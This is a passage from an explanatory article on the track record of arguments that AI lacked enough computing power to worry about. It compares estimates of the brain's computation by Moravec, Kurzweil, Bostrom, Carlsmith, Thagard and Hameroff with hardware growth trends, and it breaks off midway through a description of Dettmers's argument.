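# The track record of arguments that AI had too little computing power to worry about

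## The argument from computing power and how it is measured

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have often relied on comparing computers with the human brain. On this view, the brain does far more computing than any affordable machine, so AI can't match human abilities until machines catch up. From the 1990s to the 2010s, scientists and engineers put numbers on this comparison and often concluded that such AI was decades or even a century away. Some added that there was therefore little to worry about. This reasoning is one kind of compute-ceiling argument, an argument that AI will stay below some level because the computation it needs is unavailable, unaffordable or physically impossible.

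The comparison between computers and brains is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In *The Brain Computing Machine*, written for electrical engineers, the physician Warren McCulloch (1949) described the brain as a machine of some ten billion relays, its nerve cells. He reckoned that ENIAC, an early American computer built from vacuum tubes, had no more relays than a flatworm. A tube computer with as many relays as a human brain, he wrote, would not fit in a large building and would need Niagara Falls for power and the Niagara River for cooling. He estimated that the brain used 2.4 watts. McCulloch thought engineers could not hope to compete with nature until they could print the parts of a tube on plastic, with films a single molecule thick between them. He did not say what year that would happen, and he was already interested in the transistor.

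### Five premises and a formula

Later writers supplied the year. Their reasoning comes down to five premises, the fourth of which follows from the first three:

1. The brain performs B operations per second.
2. AI worth worrying about needs a machine that performs about B.
3. Affordable machines perform M operations per second, and M doubles every T years.
4. Such AI is therefore T × log2(B/M) years away.
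5. That is too far off to worry about.

The term log2(B/M) is the number of doublings between M and B. Suppose the brain performs 10^15 operations per second, an affordable machine performs 10^12, and machines double in speed every two years. The gap is a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings, so the wait is about 20 years. If the brain performs 10^18 instead, the wait is about 40 years, so even a thousandfold mistake about the brain moves the date by only two decades. Each extra factor of ten in B adds about 3.3 doublings, or between six and seven years when T is 2. A mistake about T scales the whole wait. With the first set of figures, a doubling time of one year gives 10 years and a doubling time of three years gives 30. If M stops growing before it reaches B, as the physicist Lawrence Krauss argued on grounds of energy, machines never match the brain.

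The Foresight Institute's *HEPP* (short for "human equivalent processing power"), an essay whose writer also wrote the 2007 book *Beyond AI*, estimates when a personal computer would match the brain's processing power. The brain has up to 10¹¹ neurons, each with up to 10⁴ connections, firing up to 10² times a second. Multiplying these gives 10¹⁷, which the essay reduces to 10¹⁶ because all three figures are maxima and the brain does not run at full capacity. A top-end personal computer of 2007 rated 10¹¹. Computing power at a constant price grew about 300-fold per decade, so the 100,000-fold gap would take two decades to close, which pointed to the late 2020s.

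His own best guess at the requirement was lower, about 13.5, and he expected machines of that power to cost $1,000 around 2020. He had to revise this forecast two years after the book. Graphics processors, chips that perform many calculations in parallel, had reached a couple of trillion operations per second for roughly $500. Sixteen of them would reach a rating of 13.5 for about $8,000, and he now considered such a machine within reach of a hobbyist. His estimate of the brain's computing power had not changed. Premise 3 had failed because he had not accounted for graphics processors, which suddenly raised M.

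The formula can produce early dates as well as late ones. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that computers were a million times less powerful than intelligent nervous systems and thought that engineers could close the gap in ten years. That would take about 20 doublings, so he was in effect assuming one every six months. He reasoned that existing electronics could already deliver more power than existing computers did. Premise 5, by contrast, is a judgment about priorities, and a person who accepts the first four premises may still think 20 years is short notice.

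### Units, Moore's law and the cost of training

The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures speed. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a year performs about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. Older writers used MIPS, millions of instructions per second. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, estimated the whole brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, by scaling up from the retina. Instructions and floating-point operations differ, but most writers treat them as equal in order-of-magnitude estimates.

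Neither unit accounts for memory or for moving information around inside a machine, so a computer can match the brain in FLOP/s and still be unable to do the brain's work. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* identifies moving information as a frequent bottleneck in large computers. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes of memory to store its connections. Izhikevich did not have that much, so his program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step.

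The figure for M depends on which machine one counts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* uses the fastest computer of the late 1990s, which performed 1.5 trillion operations per second. Reaching his estimate of 10^17 for the brain would take 16 doublings, or 32 years if computing power doubles every two years and 24 if it doubles every eighteen months. In a 1998 paper carried by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Moravec objected to counting such machines, asking why anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to imitate one human when millions of inexpensive humans were available. He thought AI research had to wait for affordable computing power. If the affordable machine is a thousand times slower than the fastest one, the wait grows by ten doublings.

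For T, most writers used Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed that the density of circuits on microchips was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years from then on. His observation was about the number of components on a chip, but Premise 3 depends on operations per second per dollar, which clock speed, chip design and price also affect. Writers have called growth in either one Moore's law. The Foresight Institute essayist used the name for a gain of 2.5 powers of ten per decade, which implies a doubling about every 14 months. Doubling every two years gives only 1.5 powers of ten per decade, and at that rate the essayist's gap of five powers of ten would have taken 33 years to close instead of 20.

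The premises also have no term for training. B is running compute, the speed a finished system needs to operate. Modern AI systems learn from very large numbers of examples, and the total FLOP this takes is their training compute. ResNet-152, an image classifier that Carlsmith cites, uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times more. A laboratory may therefore own a machine fast enough to run a brain-level system long before it can train one, so omitting training biases the formula towards early dates.

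### Four ways to estimate the brain's computation

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for his report, which he wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He sorted the existing estimates of B by method.

The mechanistic method estimates how much computation a model of the brain's parts would need. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the junctions at which one neuron signals to another. Carlsmith assumes that each synapse receives a spike, the neuron's electrical pulse, between 0.1 and 1 times a second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 spike arrivals per second. A simple model uses one FLOP per arrival to add the synapse's strength to the receiving cell's voltage. Using 100 FLOP per arrival leaves room to model learning and how a synapse's effect unfolds over time. The resulting estimate is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, and the computation needed to model whether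 each neuron fires falls in the same range.

Much of the disagreement among earlier estimates of this kind came from the assumed firing rate. Several used 100 spikes per second, as *HEPP* did for its upper figure. Carlsmith thinks that is far too high, mainly because one study of the brain's energy use found that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would consume more energy than the whole brain normally does. At one spike per second, *HEPP*'s upper figure falls from 10^17 to 10^15.

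Counting parts can give estimates that are far too low or far too high. If a faithful model had to update every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived, the starting figure would rise to between 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP/s. Carlsmith also tested the method on the V100, a graphics processor whose actual speed he knew. The chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 clock cycles per second. Counting one FLOP per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about 200,000 times the chip's actual speed of about 10^14 FLOP/s.

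The functional method avoids this by looking at what part of the brain does. The researcher finds a region whose job a computer can already do, measures how much computing power the computer uses for it, and scales up to the whole brain. Moravec's retina estimate is the classic example. Carlsmith made a similar comparison between image-recognition programs and the visual cortex and got between 10^13 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, depending on how much of the cortex's work he assumed the program did and how much larger he thought it would have to be to see as reliably as a person. Estimates based on neural networks that predict the firing of retinal cells are higher, between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s. He gives these little weight because nobody has shown that the networks need to be as large as they are.

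Carlsmith's "limit method" uses physics to set an upper bound on B. According to Landauer's principle, a computer that erases one bit of information must release at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat at body temperature. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Converting this into a bound on FLOP/s requires assuming that each useful step in the brain erases at least one bit and that one FLOP can stand in for that step. Carlsmith finds both assumptions plausible but does not regard the bound as certain, because computation that erases nothing is possible in theory. He is persuaded more by the inefficiency of brain tissue, where a single spike in the cortex releases more than ten billion times the minimum heat for erasing a bit.

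The communication method measures traffic instead of arithmetic. AI Impacts, a research group, multiplied the number of synapses by the firing rate and estimated that signals cross between 18 and 640 trillion connections per second in the brain. The best supercomputer in the rankings of November 2014 scored 23 trillion on a comparable test. In its own version of premises 3 and 4, the group estimated that matching the brain's traffic cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour and that prices fell tenfold about every four years, so the cost would drop below $100 an hour in seven to fourteen years. The group also converted its traffic estimate into 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, using the ratio of FLOP/s to traffic in eight supercomputers. Carlsmith, who had not checked the method closely, put little weight on the result.

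Overall, Carlsmith judged that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance that the task requires more than 10^21. The mechanistic range he found plausible, 10^13 to 10^17, spans four powers of ten, or about 27 years at a doubling time of two years. Premise 2 treats B as a requirement, but evidence from the brain can at most show that B is enough. Carlsmith compares his task to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs by studying the only bridge in the area. That bridge can show that 100,000 bricks are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

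### Hardware-limited and software-limited AI

The formula can predict a date only if computing power is what is holding AI back. Moravec took this hardware-limited view, in which growth in computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought that software was the obstacle. McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, wrote that the computers of 30 years earlier were already fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". Marvin Minsky, another founder, held much the same opinion, according to the Foresight Institute essay. If they were right, M had passed B long before, and the formula gives a wait of zero or less for intelligent machines that had not arrived. McCarthy wrote that most AI researchers believed the field needed new fundamental ideas, and that nobody can predict when those will come.

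The two views are hard to separate, because better software lowers the speed a machine needs, and scarce hardware can delay the software. McCarthy argued that if a program needs enormous computation to match a person, its designers do not understand the task. In his view, chess programs made up for a missing idea by doing thousands or even millions of times as much computation as they would have needed with it. Moravec argued that a funding slump kept the computing power available to AI researchers roughly constant through the 1970s and 1980s, and the essayist who reports this adds that slow machines pushed researchers towards methods that ran quickly on them. Training blurs the line further because, as Carlsmith points out, it turns computation and data into software that people would not otherwise know how to write. To the extent that this works, cheap hardware can make up for missing ideas.

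### Which claims belong to the record

A claim can count for or against the argument from computing power only if it states a computing requirement and draws a conclusion about timing. McCulloch stated a requirement but drew no conclusion about timing, so he is a forerunner. The requirement can be given in energy or transistors instead of FLOP/s, and the conclusion can be "not this century" or "never" instead of a specific year.

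This leaves out many of the best-known sceptics, several of whom McCarthy lists. The philosopher John Searle thought the idea of an intelligent non-biological machine incoherent, Hubert Dreyfus said that AI was impossible, and the mathematician Roger Penrose argued from theorems about the limits of algorithms. None of these positions depends on how fast computers are. Dreyfus and the philosopher Hilary Putnam contributed to *Artificial Intelligence*, a 1988 issue of the journal *Daedalus*. In his introduction to the issue, Stephen Graubard described a field divided over its theories and over what it had taught anyone about the mind.

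Some sceptics doubted AI even though they expected the hardware to arrive. In the early 1980s a critic of Japan's national project to build intelligent computers predicted in *The New York Review of Books* that the Japanese would produce "some remarkable hardware", but thought their chances of achieving judgment and understanding in a machine were very dim. A later writer in *Skeptic* pointed out that the estimated number of neurons in the brain had risen within thirty years from between three and ten billion to 100 billion. Someone who accepted the five premises would have raised B by a factor of ten or more and moved the predicted date about seven to ten years later. The *Skeptic* writer took the revision as a sign of how little anyone understood the brain: "We don't know what to build, much less how to build it."

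## Moravec, Kurzweil and the forecast of brain-level hardware by the 2020s

Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected brain-level hardware to arrive on a predictable schedule and intelligent machines to follow. In the 1990s this was the optimistic view. Moravec wrote that many long-time AI researchers scoffed at the idea of fully intelligent machines within a few decades and thought a few centuries more believable. He usually put such machines forty or fifty years away, and the price of computing was his main reason for not expecting them sooner.

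### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it well and robot-vision programs already did similar work. His estimate has four steps:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each reports edges or movement in its own patch of the image. The retina handles about ten images per second, which makes ten million detections per second.
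2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size, it is worth 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.
4. A machine that imitates a person makes economic sense only if it costs less than a person. Moravec set the price of its "brain" at about $1,000.

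In his essay *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec called the scaling in step 3 "a risky extrapolation" and estimated that personal computers in 1999 were a million times too weak to match the human brain. Closing that gap would take 20 doublings. They would be complete by 2019 at one doubling a year, the pace he reported for the 1990s, or by 2029 at one every eighteen months, the pace of the 1980s. His forecast of cheap brain-level machines in the 2020s therefore allowed for some slowing of progress, but he did not expect it to stop. In the mid-1970s, engineers had published detailed reasons why chips were close to their limits, and chips had then improved faster than before.

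Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so at chess the machine was equivalent to an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would explain why the two were so evenly matched. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have been about as easy to defend, so the comparison gives his estimate little support.

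The journal that carried the paper also published *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), which the economist Robin Hanson opened. In it, Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina is typical of the brain, because the retina is a thin sheet while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may do more computing in the same space. He also preferred to compare numbers of neurons. The retina has about 10^8 and the brain 10^11 to 10^12, a ratio of 1,000 to 10,000. Sandberg concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten or a hundred times too small, but this ratio is smaller than Moravec's and so gives a lower figure, 10^12 to 10^13 instructions per second. Sandberg's separate estimate for the cortex was higher than Moravec's figure. He counted 10^14 links between small columns of neurons, each carrying 100 spikes per second, which makes 10^16 events per second.

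Moravec replied that evolution can produce two small neurons as easily as one large one, so volume is the better guide. He accepted that the retina might do more or less computing for its size than the rest of the brain, and that his estimate could be wrong in either direction. The figures in this exchange range from 10^12 to 10^16, a difference equal to about 13 years of progress at one doubling a year. Another commentator, Paul Hughes, thought that structures inside each neuron would raise the requirement at least a hundredfold. Moravec answered that he had measured what a whole piece of tissue does, so his total already included whatever happens inside the cells.

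The computing power required also depends on how closely a programmer copies the brain. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec explained that simulating every neuron would need little new insight but a great deal of computation. A program that reproduced the work of larger regions would need less computation but would be harder to write. He allowed that existing computers might even run humanlike intelligence in some highly abstract form, as McCarthy believed. The figure of 10^14 is therefore an estimate for only one route to AI, in which programs match the efficiency of robot vision.

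### Waiting for cheap machines

Moravec thought that decades of AI research had produced so little because researchers had lacked fast hardware. In computer vision, 1 MIPS was enough to track a white line, 10 MIPS to follow complex patches of grey, and 100 MIPS to follow a road. From 1960 to 1990 general computing power grew 100,000-fold, but AI programs still ran on about 1 MIPS. After 1990 the power available to a program doubled every year and reached 500 MIPS by 1998. Programs began to recognise speech, and robots drove across the country. Chess was an exception to the earlier shortage because computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity, and chess programs rose to world-champion level.

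Comparing chess with the rest of AI is useful because the two went through the same decades with different hardware. Hanson objected to the choice of examples. He argued that many AI researchers had avoided chess, image analysis and speech recognition because they expected processor speed to limit progress there. They had chosen problems on which they thought programs lacked knowledge, so success at chess could not show that they were wrong. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations per second and terabytes of knowledge. Hanson then asked whether faster computers would speed up the gathering of that knowledge. Moravec conceded only that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, such as when a few researchers are suddenly given enormous computing power.

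Hanson also suggested that if Moravec was right that progress depends on the power of the typical researcher's computer, a funder could speed it up by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. Moravec answered that giving all the equipment to 1 percent of the laboratories would multiply their computing power by 100 and put them about seven years ahead, but he thought the political backlash would probably cut funding by 90 percent. Hanson replied that the remaining laboratories would still be better off, and asked whether Moravec endorsed the plan.

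Moravec responded with a small model. In it, a thousand researchers each cost $100,000 a year, and each has a 100-MIPS computer that costs the same. Human-level AI requires 100 million MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year, so AI arrives in year 20. If half the researchers are fired and the rest get computers twice as powerful, it arrives in year 19. With 125 researchers it arrives in year 17, and with ten, each using a machine that costs $10 million a year, it arrives in year 14. Firing 99 percent of the researchers therefore brings AI six years sooner, provided the remaining ten can make every discovery the thousand would have made. Moravec thought they could not, because discoveries depend on trial and error and on luck.

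Hanson called this the start of a model, but it still needed a rule for how the rate of discovery depends on the number of researchers and the power of their machines. He noted that if extra researchers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. The exchange weakened the claim that hardware determines the date. Moravec wanted to keep a thousand researchers because the software would take a lot of human work, and such slow work could finish long after the hardware arrived.

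The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's figure, and he expected their successors to pass it within ten years, but he did not think anyone would use them to imitate people. David Villa, another commentator, suggested that $20 million would be a reasonable price for proving that human-level AI was possible, and that a little more might produce machines able to improve themselves. Moravec replied that it would cost at least hundreds of millions and that nobody with that much money saw the need. He was happy to keep "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020".

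Moravec's own paper contains a stronger objection. He expected large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, to train programs that manufacturers would then copy into any number of robots. A machine that trains one program for millions of users can justify a far higher price than a machine that does the work of one person. Moravec foresaw private investment larger than any government programme, but he expected sales of household robots to set it off. The investment came instead as the "multi-billion dollar GPU boom" (GPUs are graphics processors) that the essayist Gwern (2026) asks him about in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*.

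The engineer Dan Clemmensen questioned whether the cheap machine had to be a general-purpose computer. He guessed that less than $6,000 worth of reprogrammable chips would give a desktop computer Deep Blue's power, and that the machine could do more than play chess. Moravec answered that specialised hardware might not keep its advantage for long, since ordinary processors tend to catch up. The graphics processors that upset the Foresight Institute essayist's forecast about a decade later lend some support to Clemmensen's view.

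### What Moravec predicted for 2010

Moravec changed his forecast dates as he revised his estimate of the brain's computing power and his view of which machines AI researchers would be able to use. He described most of these changes in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004).

| Forecast made | Brain's computing power (operations per second) | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | In about ten years |
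| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | In about 20 years |
| 1988 | 10^13 | A $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 |
| 1988 | 10^13 | A $1,000 personal computer | By 2030 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer | In the 2020s |

Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain rose tenfold between 1988 and 1998 because he scaled up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. Computing costs had meanwhile fallen faster than he expected, so his forecast date for brain-level hardware hardly changed.

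The 1988 figures are central to a dispute. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, imagined a conversation in which Moravec says that his book *Mind Children* projects strong AI "in 2010 or thereabouts". Yudkowsky used this projection as an early example in his case against forecasting when AI will arrive by comparing it with biology.

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec forecast that, if computers kept improving at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would have enough power for a humanlike machine before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would have it by 2030. The forecast is about hardware, and the relevant passage is headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which means about 2028.

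Yudkowsky's inference still has some merit. Someone who thinks hardware is the main obstacle might be expected to predict AI soon after the first sufficiently powerful machine, which Moravec expected by 2010. But Moravec had stopped assuming that AI researchers would get to use that machine. He recalled in 2004 that by the mid-1980s even a supercomputer for AI seemed unlikely, so he worked out when a cheap machine would be fast enough. That recollection could be self-serving, but it is consistent with Moravec (1998), *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, which says that *Mind Children* had predicted humanlike performance from personal computers in forty years, although he remembered their price as $10,000.

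Moravec (1978) did give 2010 as a date for AI itself, in the article *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, ten years before the book. He based it on an analogy with evolution, which took about 300 million years to get from the first neurons to worms, about as long to get from worms to simple vertebrates, and another 300 million years to get to humans. Engineers seemed to be covering the same ground in steps of thirty years, with electronic switching by 1920, computers by 1950 and semi-intelligent machines by 1980. He concluded that "we ought to have truly smart machines by 2010".

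That forecast failed, but Moravec had dropped it long before 2010. In 1998 he expected four generations of robots, each lasting about a decade, comparable to a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a human. He hoped for lizard-like competence by 2010, and his preface put humanlike competence forty years away, close to the rough date of 2040 that Gwern gives for Moravec's forecast of human-level AI. His schedule therefore put a machine that could think like a person at least ten years after cheap brain-level hardware. Gwern calls the 1988 hardware forecast "remarkably accurate".

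### Kurzweil's two dates

In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence* (1992), a magazine column, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. The result was 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's later figure. A specialised neural computer of the time performed 128 million calculations per second, so by this estimate the brain was about 150 million times faster. Kurzweil assumed that the number of computing elements and the speed of each would both double every eighteen months, quadrupling the machine's power over that period. At that rate, a personal neural computer would match the brain's speed in 2012 and its memory in 2019.

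Nine years later, Kurzweil had postponed his date for matching the brain's speed by about nine years. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), he expected supercomputers to match the brain by 2010 and personal computers to do so by around 2020, though a list in the same essay gives 2023 for a $1,000 machine. His figure for the brain had not changed. The new dates also assumed that the simple calculations in a neural network would cost at least 100 times less than ordinary ones. He estimated that this brought the dates forward by about six years, so without it the $1,000 machine would arrive in the late 2020s.

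Kurzweil's confidence came from a chart of 49 calculating machines. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistor parts would be only a few atoms wide, but he expected three-dimensional circuits to continue the trend. They would be the sixth technology to do so by his count, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits.

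Kurzweil expected human-level AI to arrive later than brain-level hardware. The publisher's description of his *The Singularity is Nearer* traces his forecast of human-level intelligence by 2029 to his books of 1999 and 2005. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he called processing power "necessary but not sufficient" and argued that engineers would get the software mainly by scanning the brain in detail and copying its design. He expected them to have largely mastered the software by 2029, about nine years after a $1,000 computer matched the brain. Cheaper chips could help with the scanning, but the date also depended on how quickly neuroscientists could make sense of the scans. Hardware had a larger part in his forecast that the "singularity", when technological change would become too fast for unaided people to follow, would come in 2045. AI Impacts'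 *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* describes that date as largely an extrapolation from hardware, combined with a guess about how much machine computation would transform society.

### Bostrom's range

Bostrom took Moravec's 10^14 operations per second as a lower bound on the brain's computing power. He reached an upper bound of 10^17 by counting neurons, synapses and signals, and allowing five bits of information per signal. He calculated that if computing power doubled every 12 or 18 months, the fastest supercomputers would reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024. He added that AI researchers might have to wait up to another decade for access to such machines, and warned that Moore's law had little predictive value more than about fifteen years ahead.

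Bostrom had much less evidence for his software estimate. He thought programmers could imitate the brain's learning rules once neuroscientists knew the basic principles, and his "wild guess" was that this would take fifteen years, until about 2012. He did not count the disappointments of the 1970s and 1980s against AI, because the computers of the 1970s had about as much power as an insect's brain and had produced roughly insect-level intelligence. His later paper *When Machines Outsmart Humans* used a more cautious doubling time of two years, and he still expected supercomputers to reach the upper estimate before 2019. He added that the software problem was harder to analyse rigorously, for both optimists and sceptics.

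By October 2005, when Bostrom added a note to the 1998 paper, IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second and passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, but there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. The lack of a breakthrough was consistent with Moravec's view, since he had never expected anyone to use such a machine for AI, and McCarthy would have predicted it too. In the abstract, Bostrom had offered "the case for believing" that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the century. In March 2008 he explained that he had meant only the arguments in favour, and that he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 percent.

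## Claims that the brain computes far more than neuron counts suggest

Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10^14 operations per second and Kurzweil estimated 2 × 10^16, and both expected cheap computers of that power in the 2020s. Some critics accepted that computers would keep improving but thought both men had badly underestimated the brain. Kurzweil had counted the signals that pass between neurons, while the critics looked inside the neuron, at its proteins, internal scaffolding and the branches that collect its inputs. Their assumptions led to figures between 10^21 and 10^27 operations per second.

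### Proteins as processors

The philosopher Paul Thagard objected in *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation* (2002) that almost all computer models of the mind ignore the brain's chemistry. A typical cell contains about a billion protein molecules, some of which switch on or off when a reaction adds a cluster of atoms to them. He cited a proof that chemical reactions can carry out any computation a digital computer can, so he thought it fair to call a cell a computer. Neurons also influence one another without synapses, through hormones in the blood and gases such as nitric oxide that spread to many cells at once.

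Thagard estimated the brain's computing power by treating every protein as a small processor. He multiplied a billion proteins per cell by 100 billion neurons and got 10^17 processors. He then assumed that a neuron could reach a million others through hormones, which brought the total to 10^23 calculations per second. He admitted he did not know how to estimate the number of neurons that hormones reach.

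The first multiplication is wrong. A billion times 100 billion is 10^20, so his assumptions give 10^26. His estimate also leaves out speed. Multiplying processors by connections gives a number of connections, which equals calculations per second only if each connection performs one calculation every second. But the chemical signals he described last anywhere from milliseconds to days. And a hormone that reaches a million neurons gives them all much the same signal, which a program might represent with a single number.

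Counting proteins also implies that the rest of the body computes more than the brain does. The body has trillions of cells, and at a billion proteins each they contain at least ten times as many proteins as the brain's neurons do. Thagard did not think that livers have minds, and if a liver's proteins compute without producing thought, protein count is a poor guide to how much computing thought requires.

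Thagard concluded that computers were "much farther away" from the brain's raw power than Kurzweil and Moravec had estimated, but he gave no date. Kurzweil expected computers to reach Thagard's figure of 10^23 between 2020 and 2060, so on Kurzweil's trend the delay was less than forty years. Correcting the multiplication adds ten doublings, which would take another ten to fifteen years at the pace Thagard quoted, one doubling every 12 to 18 months.

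Thagard had better evidence that chemistry matters to thought. He described patients whose brain damage had cut the links between the regions most important for reasoning and those most important for emotion. They made very poor decisions, although their verbal and mathematical abilities were intact. He argued that emotions tell people what matters, and that programmers who hoped to evolve intelligent software would have to supply a substitute for them. This is a reason to think the software will be hard to write, but it does not show that the substitute needs 10^23 calculations per second. Thagard accepted that engineers might build intelligent computers by other means, as IBM had done in chess, though he did not expect such machines to have all the mental capacities of humans.

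### Hameroff's microtubules

Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist at the University of Arizona, attributed the extra computation to microtubules, hollow tubes of the protein tubulin that give a cell its shape and serve as tracks for moving material inside it. In a podcast interview, Skeptiko's *133. Dr. Stuart Hameroff On Quantum Consciousness and Moving Singularity Goal Posts*, he estimated that each neuron has about 10^8 tubulins, each switching 10^7 times a second. This gives 10^15 operations per second for one neuron and 10^26 for the brain. Hameroff believed that AI researchers put the figure for the whole brain, with its 100 billion neurons, at about 10^15, which by his count was the output of a single neuron. He said this pushed the goalpost "way, way downstream into the future".

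Hameroff's figures for the brain's computing power vary. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that he gave 10^25 in a talk at that year's Singularity Summit. In his 2012 article *How quantum brain biology can rescue conscious free will*, he assumed 10^9 tubulins per neuron and got 10^16 operations per second for each neuron. *Consciousness in the universe* (2014), which he wrote with the mathematician Roger Penrose, uses the same figures. Multiplying by 10^11 neurons gives 10^27 for the whole brain. In *The Easy Part of the Hard Problem* (2019), Hunt and Schooler repeated the figure for a single neuron and contrasted it with about 10^5 operations per second from the neuron's ordinary connections.

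If computing power keeps growing exponentially, even these enormous increases delay the date only by decades. The table shows how long computing power would take to grow from Kurzweil's figure for the brain to each of the higher estimates.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Extra doublings | Delay if power doubles every year | Every 18 months | Every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thagard, as published | 10^23 | 22 | 22 years | 33 years | 45 years |
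| Hameroff's 2009 talk, in The New Atlantis | 10^25 | 29 | 29 years | 43 years | 58 years |
| Hameroff on Skeptiko | 10^26 | 32 | 32 years | 48 years | 64 years |
| Hameroff and Penrose, scaled to the brain | 10^27 | 36 | 36 years | 53 years | 71 years |

Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain around 2020. A target of 10^26 moves that date to about 2052 if computing power doubles every year, as he assumed, or to about 2084 if it doubles every two years. The full range of estimates is wider, since Carlsmith's mechanistic range starts at 10^13, fourteen orders of magnitude below 10^27. Closing that gap takes about 47 doublings, or 47 to 93 years at the same two rates.

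The evidence for the higher figures is thin. Hameroff and Penrose called 10^16 operations per second per neuron a "potential" capacity and assumed the switching rate. They cited experiments in which single microtubules resonated when researchers applied alternating current at certain frequencies, some in the megahertz range. Resonance at those frequencies does not show that tubulins process information ten million times a second. Hameroff and Penrose also noted that *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, can swim, find food and learn without synapses, but this does not show how much computing its behaviour takes.

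The 10^26 figure also implies too much heat if a tubulin erases a bit each time it switches. By Landauer's principle, erasing 10^26 bits per second at body temperature releases about 300 kilowatts, while the brain runs on about 20 watts, so the figure would be too high by a factor of at least 10,000. Thagard's published figure of 10^23 would need 300 watts. The objection fails if switching erases almost nothing, but Hameroff would have to show that tubulins work this way.

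Using Hameroff's tubulin count to forecast AI dates also requires rejecting part of his larger theory. He and Penrose hold that consciousness depends on quantum events in microtubules and that no computation can reproduce human understanding. They wrote that extra computation alone would leave aspects of consciousness unexplained. If they are right, a computer running at 10^27 FLOP/s would be no closer to understanding than one running at 10^14.

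The New Atlantis reporter thought all attempts to count the brain's operations were ridiculous, because neither brains nor computers have a fundamental unit of operation. An operation that takes one computer a single step can take another computer thousands. This objection also applies to Kurzweil's count of signals, but it is weaker against Moravec's estimate, because he started from the computing power that real vision programs need.

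### Dettmers's neurons as neural networks

In 2015 Tim Dettmers, who worked on running neural networks across many processors, published the most detailed version of this argument in a blog post. He wanted to show that a technological singularity was unlikely this century. He argued that Kurzweil had based his estimate on the neuroscience of 2005 and never updated it. Since then, researchers had found that dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs, process information as well as carrying it to the cell body.

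Dettmers compared a neuron with a convolutional network, a kind of program widely used to recognise images. Such a network passes small grids of numbers, called filters, over its input, and multiplies and adds at each position. He matched the two step by step:

1. A signal reaches a synapse, which releases chemicals onto the next neuron. The effect depends on how much the synapse releases and how many receptors are there to receive it, much as a network multiplies an input by a weight.
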